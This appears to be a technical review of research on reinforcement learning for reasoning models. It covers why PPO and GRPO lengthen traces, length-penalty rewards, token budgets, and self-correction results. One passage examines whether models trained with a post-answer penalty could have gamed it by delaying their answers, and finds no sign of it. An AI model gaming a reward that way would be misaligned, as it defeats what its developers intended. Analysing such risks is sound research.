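Traces can grow during training even when the model never solves a problem, so they don't grow only because longer reasoning solves more problems. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found this in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, where they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They used four Olympiad problems that the model had failed in every attempt, so each rollout earned the same reward of −0.5. As the traces got longer, the training loss, which the algorithm tries to reduce, fell.

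To explain this, Fatemi and colleagues derived an approximate formula for PPO's average loss on a long rollout:

average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

Here T is the number of tokens, and R is the final reward minus the reward that PPO's second network predicted just before the end. The setting λ controls how far back credit for the final reward extends. At its usual value of 0.95, credit shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end, so about 95% of it falls on the last 60 tokens. The total credit is close to 20 × R however long the rollout is, and averaging divides that total by T.

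For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the average loss falls from 0.01 at 1,000 tokens to 0.0025 at 4,000, so longer wrong answers have lower loss. For a right answer with R = +1, the average loss rises from −0.02 to −0.005 over the same lengths, so shorter right answers have lower loss.

The link between loss and length in the four-problem run is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula implies that the loss on a failed rollout falls as the rollout gets longer, whatever made it longer. The growth in length is better evidence, since it cannot have come from solving more problems, but it was observed in only one model on four problems.

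When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on four Olympiad problems with GRPO instead, its responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. If every rollout fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, which leaves only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues think this penalty is smaller for short responses. So on problems the model never solves, whether traces grow or shrink can depend on the algorithm.

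#### Their objection to Liu and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues reject the argument that dividing by length makes GRPO favor long wrong answers. They point out that a longer rollout also has more terms in the sum, which offsets the larger divisor. In the example above, 1,000 penalties of 0.001 and 4,000 penalties of 0.00025 each add up to 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't justify dividing by length. The log probability of a rollout is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so an update that follows the reward faithfully applies the full advantage to every token, and the total grows with length. Dividing by length is equivalent to dividing the rollout's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is penalized a quarter as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens.

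Fatemi and colleagues offer a different argument for GRPO, based on the special token that ends a response. The update makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong rollout ended and more likely to stop where a correct one ended. Their proof holds every earlier token fixed, whereas a real update changes all of them. Learning not to stop at a wrong answer could also be useful if the model can still find the right one.

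Both teams' main prediction is that wrong answers push a model towards longer traces and right answers push it towards shorter ones. Their mathematics also overlaps more than the dispute suggests, because the PPO formula depends on length only through the division by T, a step that Liu and colleagues found in the code but not in PPO itself. Without that division, the loss would be about −R / (1 − λ) for any long rollout.

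Neither team concludes that longer traces are useless. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a model that keeps writing sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, and that training then reinforces the long trace that led to it.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) indirectly support the shared prediction in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained some models only on wrong rollouts and others only on right ones, then tested them with responses capped at 8,192 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the cap lowered AIME 2024 scores by 3.9 points after training on wrong rollouts and by 1.3 points after training on right ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the drops were 5.3 and 3.8 points. The models trained on wrong rollouts seem to rely more on long traces. Mu and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they correct for GRPO's length bias, so that bias is probably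 not the only reason traces grow longer.

### When the same division shortens traces

In experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, removing the division by length made traces longer. They used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that limits updates per rollout instead of per token. They cancelled the division by multiplying each rollout's loss by its length.

| Model and training method | Average length | AIME 2024 accuracy |
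|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 2,611 tokens | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 3,940 tokens | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 6,757 tokens | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, corrected | 11,014 tokens | 83.6% |

This doesn't contradict the result for Dr. GRPO, because dividing by length has two opposite effects. It favors short right answers and long wrong ones, so whether traces grow or shrink depends on which kind influences the update more. Liu, Yin and colleagues say that GSPO's limits discard more wrong rollouts than right ones, so right answers have more influence and traces shrink. They expect the two effects to roughly balance in ordinary GRPO, which would make the bias smaller than *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests.

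The size of the bias also depends on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That model's rollouts for a single question varied greatly in length, so dividing by length gave them very unequal weights. Rollouts from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Fatemi and colleagues used varied less than half as much relative to their average length, and training on that model was stable.

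Even the batch size can determine whether responses grow or shrink during training. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues first sampled rollouts for 512 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 questions at a time, so the later updates used rollouts from an outdated version of the model. Response length and benchmark scores both fell. When they sampled and updated on 64 questions at a time, length rose throughout training and the scores held steady.

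Giving every token equal weight also has a drawback. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that wrong rollouts dominate the update if they are longer than right ones. In their experiments, equal weight per token gave higher peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's original rule did better at the end of training, by almost 3 points on one training set and about 1 point on the other.

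### Habits that spread to easy questions

Neither explanation so far accounts for growth on questions that a model already answers correctly every time, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked such questions and found that responses to them still got longer during training. Responses to test questions also got longer, and the same thing happened when the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

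Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both hard and easy questions, though responses to hard questions lengthened more. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard questions, then does so on all questions because the same weights produce all its responses. These words tend to start a new stretch of reasoning, so using them slightly more often can add many tokens.

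The experiment shows that the difficulty of easy questions doesn't explain why traces grow longer on them. It can't show why the model learned to write longer traces on hard questions, because it used standard GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length. Useful exploration and the bias this division creates towards long failures could both have caused the growth.

### Are shorter traces more often right?

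Fatemi and colleagues argue that brevity and correctness are correlated. They compared the average length of right and wrong answers from four models. The last two models in the table were not trained to write long reasoning traces.

| Model | MATH500, right / wrong | AIME 2024, right / wrong | MMLU-STEM, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
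| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

All lengths are in tokens, and MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. Wrong answers are longer than correct ones in every comparison. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern across six mathematics benchmarks, even among responses that finished well within the token limit, so cut-off responses are not the main reason for it.

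But these averages mix easy and hard questions, and hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question 10 times each. It writes 1,000 tokens on every easy attempt and gets 9 right, and it writes 9,000 tokens on every hard attempt and gets 1 right. Its right answers average 1,800 tokens and its wrong ones 8,200, although length doesn't affect accuracy on either question. Liu and colleagues suggest this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers are longer.

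Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need longer traces, but that for any one question, shorter attempts are more likely to be right. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the gap.

Shorter traces are not always more accurate, though. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) put the attempts at each AIME 2024 problem on a scale from shortest to longest. For DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell.

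Even within one question, a long trace may result from failure rather than cause it. A model that makes an early mistake may keep writing because its results are inconsistent. Fatemi and colleagues describe "deadends", points after which a correct answer is unlikely and models often repeat themselves endlessly. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether models write more because they recognize a hard question or the extra text introduces errors. Training the same model to write at different lengths is a more direct test, and Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaks at a middle length.

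### A second round of training on eight problems

If wrong answers lengthen traces and right answers shorten them, training on problems that a model can sometimes solve should make it more concise, even without a length penalty in the reward. Fatemi and colleagues first tested this on three sets of four AIME problems, on which the model had average solve rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Accuracy rose on all three sets as responses got shorter, with both PPO and GRPO.

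They therefore propose training in two phases. The first uses hard problems to build ability, and traces may grow longer. The second uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally. They treated DeepSeek's distilled models as having completed the first phase and trained them on the second, using PPO on just eight MATH problems. A correct boxed answer earned +1, an incorrect boxed answer −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer −1.

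| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, before and after | Tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 84.2%, 81.0% | 4,842, 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 30.0% | 12,104, 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC23 | 70.6%, 69.4% | 7,847, 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6%, 53.1% | 2,597, 821 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.9%, 90.3% | 3,718, 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3%, 51.7% | 10,510, 6,632 |
| 7B, AMC23 | 89.4%, 88.1% | 5,674, 3,220 |
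| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7%, 58.1% | 1,093, 701 |

Average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy held steady or improved. Average accuracy did rise slightly, but the whole increase comes from MMLU-STEM. On the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons. The gain on MMLU-STEM may come partly from the reward for boxing an answer, which could help a model that had often failed to give one in the expected form. The team chose checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy, and they note that other checkpoints were more accurate.

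The second phase helped much more when the model always chose its most probable next token, a setting in which reasoning models often do badly. With that setting, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024.

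## Can reward shorten traces without losing accuracy?

Reward can shorten traces without losing much accuracy, within limits. Several length rewards have cut traces by a quarter to a half while average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks stayed within about three points of its starting value. Traces usually shorten most on easy questions, while accuracy usually falls most on hard ones. Some reports of shorter traces with no loss of accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the starting model had never been trained with reinforcement learning or because a token limit cut off its answers during testing.

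Fatemi and colleagues shortened traces without rewarding brevity, by training on problems that the model could sometimes solve. A more direct method is to add a length penalty, a reward term that lowers the score of longer rollouts.

### A penalty on long right answers

Several later studies compare their methods with a reward from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

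reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / sd))

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation (sd) come from the lengths of the right answers to the same question, so an 8,000-token answer to a hard problem is never compared with a 500-token answer to an easy one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, the rewards are as follows.

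| Rollout | σ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, one sd shorter than average | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Right, average length | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Right, one sd longer than average | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | not used | 0 |

A right answer earns at least 0.6 however long it is, so it always earns more than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette proved that an ideal model trained on this reward would always give the shortest right answer to every question. The proof assumes that the model can learn any set of response probabilities, so it is a poor guide to what a short training run does to a real model.

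The team took two models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. The larger model used 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, while its accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 points respectively. The penalty therefore shortened traces least and reduced accuracy most on AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark. With α = 0.2, token use fell by 83% on GSM8K and by 27% on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 4 points.

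Traces on MATH500 and AIME also became shorter without the penalty (α = 0), so the penalty did not cause all of the shortening. Arora and Zanette attribute this to the training software, which divided each response's loss by its length. When they removed that division, training with α = 0 no longer changed the length. Measuring a penalty's effect therefore requires a second run that is identical except for the penalty.

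### How normalization inflates a small penalty

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make a mild length penalty very strong. If the three right rollouts in the table form one group, their rewards span less than 0.2, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.075, so their advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. For comparison, an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 gives advantages of +1.41 and −0.71 in a group with one right and two wrong answers. A right answer that is somewhat longer than average is therefore penalized about as heavily as a wrong one.

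Lowering α doesn't help. Reducing it from 0.4 to 0.004 makes the differences between rewards a hundred times smaller, but their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it gives the same advantages. When Arora and Zanette trained with this normalization, traces shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

They fixed this by skipping the division and subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. The three right rollouts then get +0.14, 0 and −0.14, while a single right rollout grouped with two wrong ones gets +0.80. Correctness again outweighs length, and α controls the strength of the length penalty as intended.

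*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a different problem, which arises when a group contains wrong answers. Suppose a right answer receives a reward of 1 minus 0.0001 per token, a wrong one receives 0, and two of eight rollouts are right, both with 4,000 tokens. Each right answer receives 0.6 and the group mean is 0.15, so before normalization each has an advantage of 0.45. Without the penalty it would be 0.75. The penalty lowers both advantages by 0.30, even though the two right answers are equally long, because the wrong answers have no length penalty, which distorts the comparison.

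Peng and colleagues therefore compare lengths only among correct answers. They also multiply the length term by the share of rollouts that are correct, so length affects the reward less on hard questions.

Their diagnosis may not explain the worst failures. In the example, the penalty multiplies every reward in the group by 0.6, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantage of +1.73. They also ran GRPO with a plain length penalty on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a distilled model that its developers had already trained further with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell most on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, from 86.9% to 77.2%, as responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. Normalization in groups where every answer is right seems a likelier cause of the GSM8K drop, since easy questions produce such groups most often.

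### Setting a token budget

Some rewards give the model a target or a limit instead of comparing rollouts with one another. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) let the user choose the length. They added the instruction "Think for N tokens" to each training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |N − length|

A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. This rewards padding. If a question needs 300 tokens and the user asks for 2,000, the model does best by continuing to write. A second version treats N as a maximum:

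reward = correct × (0.5 + 0.0003 × (N − length)), kept between 0 and 1

A correct answer that uses exactly its budget of N tokens earns a reward of 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens under budget earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 over earns 0.2.

The model, trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B, came within about 3% of the requested length on average in mathematics but missed it by 20% to 40% in other subjects. With the maximum-length reward, it averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, using about 816 tokens per response. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 45.6% using about 840 tokens.

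Aggarwal and Welleck compared their models' accuracy with that of a copy of DeepScaleR trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length instructions. The exact-length model scored about 1% lower than this copy, and the maximum-length model matched it. The comparison measures the effect of the length instructions but not of the 4,000-token limit itself, since DeepScaleR's developers had trained it with a 24,000-token limit. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with longer responses would close the remaining gap.

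*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule. It kept the ordinary reward for right answers but cut responses off at a token limit, so an unfinished response earned nothing. It lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. On DeepScaleR, this gave an average accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 61.7% when going straight to 2,000, with responses of about the same length.

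The limit applied only in training, and the models still exceeded it when a test allowed longer responses. After the 2,000-token round, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024, down from 15,484. Accuracy again fell most on hard problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, dropped from 78.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 but only from 95.1% to 93.8% on MATH500. The researchers deliberately accepted some of this loss by choosing the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

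### Charging more on easy questions

A fixed limit treats a school word problem and an Olympiad problem alike. The Adaptive Length Penalty of Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, makes tokens more expensive on questions the model usually gets right:

reward = correct − β × length × share of rollouts that are right

If 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, the penalty per token is fifteen times as large as when only one is. The share of correct rollouts always counts as at least one in 16, so the penalty stays above zero on questions the model never solves.

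With the penalty, DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses to MATH-500 questions shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But responses were cut off at 4,096 tokens, and an average of 3,906 means that the original model rarely finished an AIME problem. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, in tests by Hou and colleagues, the original model scored 40.3% on AIME 2024. So the penalty taught the model to do more within 4,096 tokens, but these results don't show that it kept the accuracy the original model has with a higher limit.

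Xiang and colleagues also report that the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. This is better evidence of adaptation, although the cap also lowered the original model's ratio by cutting off its longest responses.

With β at one ten-millionth, the penalty that produced these savings was less than 0.001 even for 8,000 tokens. GRPO's normalization probably explains how such a small penalty could halve the length of responses. In a group of right answers with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 however small β is. In a group that also contains wrong answers, such a small penalty has little effect. If the training software normalized in the usual way, the penalty therefore mostly affected training on questions that the model always got right. It would also have favored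 short responses to questions the model always got wrong, which was probably not intended.

*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that applies the length reward only if every rollout for a question is correct. The model is therefore never rewarded for a short wrong answer, and it faces no pressure to shorten its reasoning on hard questions until it consistently gets them right.

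### Charging only for text after the answer

Total length doesn't show which part of a trace is unnecessary. An obvious candidate is the checking that follows a right answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, subtracts from the reward the share of the response that comes after the first correct answer. A 4,000-token response that first reaches the right answer at token 2,500 loses 1,500 / 4,000, or 0.375. There is no penalty for correcting an earlier wrong answer, and no length penalty when the final answer is wrong.

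Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own traces, and in one variant they removed the closing summary from those traces. For Qwen3-8B, average response length across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and other subjects fell from about 8,300 tokens to 7,475 after fine-tuning and to 5,918 after reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1% after fine-tuning, then fell to 68.7% after reinforcement learning.

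On one AIME problem about a lottery, the original model reached the right answer, 116, and then checked it seven times. The trained model stopped after reaching the answer. Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the omitted checks solved the problem by a second method, which may matter for accuracy. They also acknowledge that removing the summary may make responses harder to read.

The trained models don't seem to have avoided this penalty by delaying their answers, though in principle they could have, since text before the answer isn't penalized. On AIME 2024 and 2025, they wrote shorter traces and were more accurate than the original model with its traces cut at the first right answer, so training must also have shortened the reasoning before the answer.

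*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the length penalty to wrong answers too. In traces from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the text came after the model had settled on its answer, and the figure was slightly higher when that answer was wrong. The reward penalizes only this final stretch. Its start can be hard to find because the answer may be a number that also appears in the question or in an intermediate step. The researchers tried written rules and a trained locator. The locator picked exactly the right sentence in 66% of the traces they checked by hand and was usually close when it missed.

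Chang and colleagues report that, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 53% fewer tokens with 16% higher accuracy, and a 7-billion-parameter model used 57% fewer tokens with 12% higher accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from traces finishing within the token limit. When the team limited the smaller model to 8,192 tokens before training, 23% of its unfinished traces already contained the right answer.

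### An AI judge of conciseness

Two traces of equal length can differ in how much of their text is useful. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) therefore used an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate each trace from 1 (wordy) to 10 (concise), regardless of correctness. A trace with a right answer received a tenth of its rating as reward, and one with a wrong answer received nothing. The paper compared this reward with Arora and Zanette's penalty on five benchmarks, using the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

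| Reward | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.3% | 100% |
| Length penalty, α = 0.1 | 49.8% | 50% |
| Length penalty, α = 0.2 | 49.3% | 44% |
| Length penalty, α = 0.6 | 43.5% | 35% |
| Judge's rating, right answers only | 49.3% | 34% |
| Judge's rating plus separate reward for correctness | 44.0% | 16% |

At about a third of the original length, the judge's rating gave accuracy nearly 6 points higher than the length penalty did. The headline figure of 31 times fewer tokens comes from the last row and applies only to the easiest MATH problems. Across all of MATH500, the version in that row lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 68.6%.

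The rise from 45.3% to 49.3% is harder to interpret. On MATH500, Dumitru and colleagues measured 71.4% for the starting model, while Hou and colleagues measured 82.9% for the same model. A model with a low starting score can improve by finishing more responses or giving answers in the expected form, without reasoning better.

The reward also depends heavily on the judge. With the weaker GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the trained model still used 95% as many tokens as before training, and nearly twice as many on GSM8K. Dumitru and colleagues report that training with the better judge raised the model's conciseness ratings from 4.5 to 7.1, but the same judge supplied both the ratings and the training reward.

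### When the starting model flatters the penalty

The next table shows average results before and after training. The last column indicates whether the starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each method was tested on its own set of benchmarks, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Method and starting model | Tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Earlier reinforcement learning |
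|---|---|---|---|
| Falling token limit, distilled 1.5B | 10,355, 3,574 | 56.8%, 57.4% | No |
| Falling token limit, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914, 3,370 | 65.7%, 63.2% | Yes |
| Falling token limit, QwQ-32B | 8,763, 4,494 | 85.6%, 82.4% | Yes |
| Lengths compared among right answers, distilled 1.5B | 6,612, 4,908 | 65.0%, 68.5% | No |
| Lengths compared among right answers, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4,522, 3,095 | 72.5%, 72.2% | Yes |
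| Charge after first right answer, distilled 7B | 6,272, 4,612 | 50.3%, 50.7% | No |
| Charge after first right answer, Qwen3-1.7B | 7,619, 5,918 | 50.9%, 48.3% | No |
| Charge after first right answer, Qwen3-8B | 8,298, 5,918 | 69.9%, 68.7% | No |
| Charge after first right answer, Qwen3-32B | 7,294, 4,372 | 74.8%, 72.2% | Yes |
| Judge of conciseness, distilled 1.5B | 100%, 34% | 45.3%, 49.3% | No |
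| Judge of conciseness, STILL-3-1.5B | 100%, 26% | 50.9%, 46.7% | Yes |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 4.2 points in all five rows where the starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and rose in four of the other six. A model that has only learned to imitate another model's traces can usually still improve through training on right answers, and that improvement can hide the accuracy lost to the length penalty.

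Peng and colleagues separated the effect of the length penalty from that of reinforcement learning itself by also training without a penalty. This raised the distilled model from 65.0% to 68.1%, nearly all of the gain in the table, and left DeepScaleR's average unchanged at 72.5%. Compared with these runs, their penalty saved 19% of tokens on the distilled model with accuracy 0.4 points higher, and 26% on DeepScaleR with accuracy 0.3 points lower. These savings are smaller than most papers report, but they are good evidence that a carefully designed penalty can shorten traces with almost no loss of accuracy. In the same comparison, training with a 4,000-token limit brought the distilled model to 66.7%, which is above its original 65.0% but below the 68.1% it reached without the limit.

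### The same training at many lengths

A single run per method cannot show how accuracy changes as the penalty gets stronger. In work that the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of the same models at different penalty strengths. Within each model and subject, every run used the same questions, settings and number of training steps.

The experiments used the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Those on the distilled model compared two penalty-free versions of GRPO, Arora and Zanette's reward, the Adaptive Length Penalty, and a method that gives short correct answers more weight in the update without changing their reward. Those on the Qwen3 models compared only penalty-free training and the Adaptive Length Penalty. The tests covered four mathematics benchmarks and, for the distilled model, two programming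 benchmarks.

In most cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best penalized version, which had a moderate penalty, scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The difference is only about one and a half of the benchmark's 30 problems. However, the distilled model also did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and in programming.

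The results were weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the penalty saved tokens without improving accuracy. Among the penalized versions, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on three of the four benchmarks, but the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat that peak.

On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, accuracy instead kept rising with trace length throughout the tested range, from 27.4% to 35.6% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% on Qwen3-4B-Base. For both models, the shortest traces were about 8 points less accurate than the longest. Nohara and colleagues think even their longest traces may have been too short to reach peak accuracy on problems this hard.

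Two checks on the distilled model rule out simple explanations for the peak. Strongly penalized models still did worse when the team gave every run the same computing time, so generating less text in training does not explain their results. The pattern also persisted when the test's limit was 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so the longest responses were not failing just because they were cut off.

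These experiments still don't fully isolate the effect of length, because each point on the curve is a separately trained model, and a strong penalty can change what a model learns as well as how much it writes. The best penalty strength also differed between models and methods, so a developer has to search for it.

#### A method they could not reproduce

Nohara and colleagues also tried Group Filtered Policy Optimization, a 2025 method that samples many responses but trains on only some of them. They used its simplest form, which keeps the 8 shortest of 16 responses. On both models they tested, responses grew longer than with no length control, although the method's developers had reported shorter outputs. Responses seemed shorter early in training only because the software recorded the average length after discarding the long ones.

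Their explanation is that the filter discards long wrong answers before training can penalize them. This fits the evidence that traces grow partly because long failures are penalized too weakly. The test covered only one configuration, so other versions of the method may still work.

### Why the most common answer keeps improving

Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and took the most common answer. That answer was right more often as traces got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

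| | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, share of responses that are right | 90% | 65% |
| Problem B, share of responses that are right | 30% | 45% |
| Problem B, share giving the most common wrong answer | 50% | 20% |
| Average accuracy of one response | 60% | 55% |
| Problems on which the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With longer traces, the right answer becomes more common than the wrong one on problem B, so the accuracy of the most common answer rises. But more responses to problem A are wrong, and average accuracy falls. In the experiments, the share of responses that differed from the most common answer rose at long lengths in most settings. For the distilled model and Qwen3-1.7B, it was often high at very short lengths too, where no single answer dominated.

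This explains the peak arithmetically, but not why individual long traces go wrong. They may give the model more chances to make a mistake or abandon a good answer.

The best length therefore depends on how the developer uses the model. A developer who samples one response should train for an intermediate length, while one who takes a majority vote over many responses may do better with longer traces, though this takes much more compute. On AIME 2025, where the two Qwen3 models were still improving, majority-vote accuracy and single-response accuracy rose together.

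### Length rewards in released models

Companies adopted length rewards early. Moonshot AI used one in the reinforcement learning of Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, it scores each response by where its length falls between the shortest and longest responses to the same question. The shortest and longest therefore differ by the same reward whether they are 50 tokens apart or 5,000, so the reward can exaggerate trivial differences in length, much as GRPO's normalization does. Arora and Zanette note that it seems to have no setting for trading accuracy against length, unlike their own reward.

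NAVER, a South Korean internet company, used the two length rewards from *L1* to train its reasoning model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). After ordinary training on right answers, the developers ran about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the maximum-length one. They chose the budget from five sizes between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, a much wider range than Aggarwal and Welleck used.

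Other developers offer effort levels instead of token counts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have low, medium and high settings. These settings let someone choose the length once they know the question, which a single penalty fixed in training cannot do. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the penalty that worked best on AIME 2024 would have kept the model well below its best accuracy on AIME 2025.

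## Can reward teach a model to correct its own mistakes?

Reward can teach a model to revise its answers so that they improve overall, but the gains are small when the model has no outside signal that it made an error. In the best-known experiment, most of the improvement in mathematics came from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, and little came from fixing more wrong answers. Training for revision helps much more when a failed test or an answer key shows the model that its answer is wrong.

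### Two attempts and no hint

In the standard test, the model answers a question, then receives an instruction to correct any error and rewrite its solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The experimenter counts the answers that change from wrong to right (fixed) and from right to wrong (spoiled), each as a share of all questions:

second accuracy = first accuracy + fixed − spoiled

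The separate counts matter because models that behave very differently can have the same net change. A model that fixes 2 answers in 100 and spoils 1 gains one percentage point, as does a model that fixes 20 and spoils 19, but only the first reliably leaves right answers alone.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that prompting a model to correct itself usually made it less accurate. In each of two rounds, they asked the model to review its answer, write feedback and answer again. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%, while GPT-3.5 lost about a point. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. The team suspected that the test's wrong options look plausible and that asking for a review pushes the model to switch answers.

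Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the true answer to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues used the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose, to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question each request to try again rules out an option. Another reported gain, on a constrained writing task, came from a feedback prompt that explained the task better than the first prompt. With a fuller first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

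Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required setting each variable to true or false so that a formula held. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 17.9% of its answers and spoiled none, and DeepSeek V3.1 fixed 14.5% and spoiled 0.4%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.8% and spoiled 13.3%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.6% and spoiled 9.3%. So whether a second look helps still depends heavily on how easily the model can check its answer.

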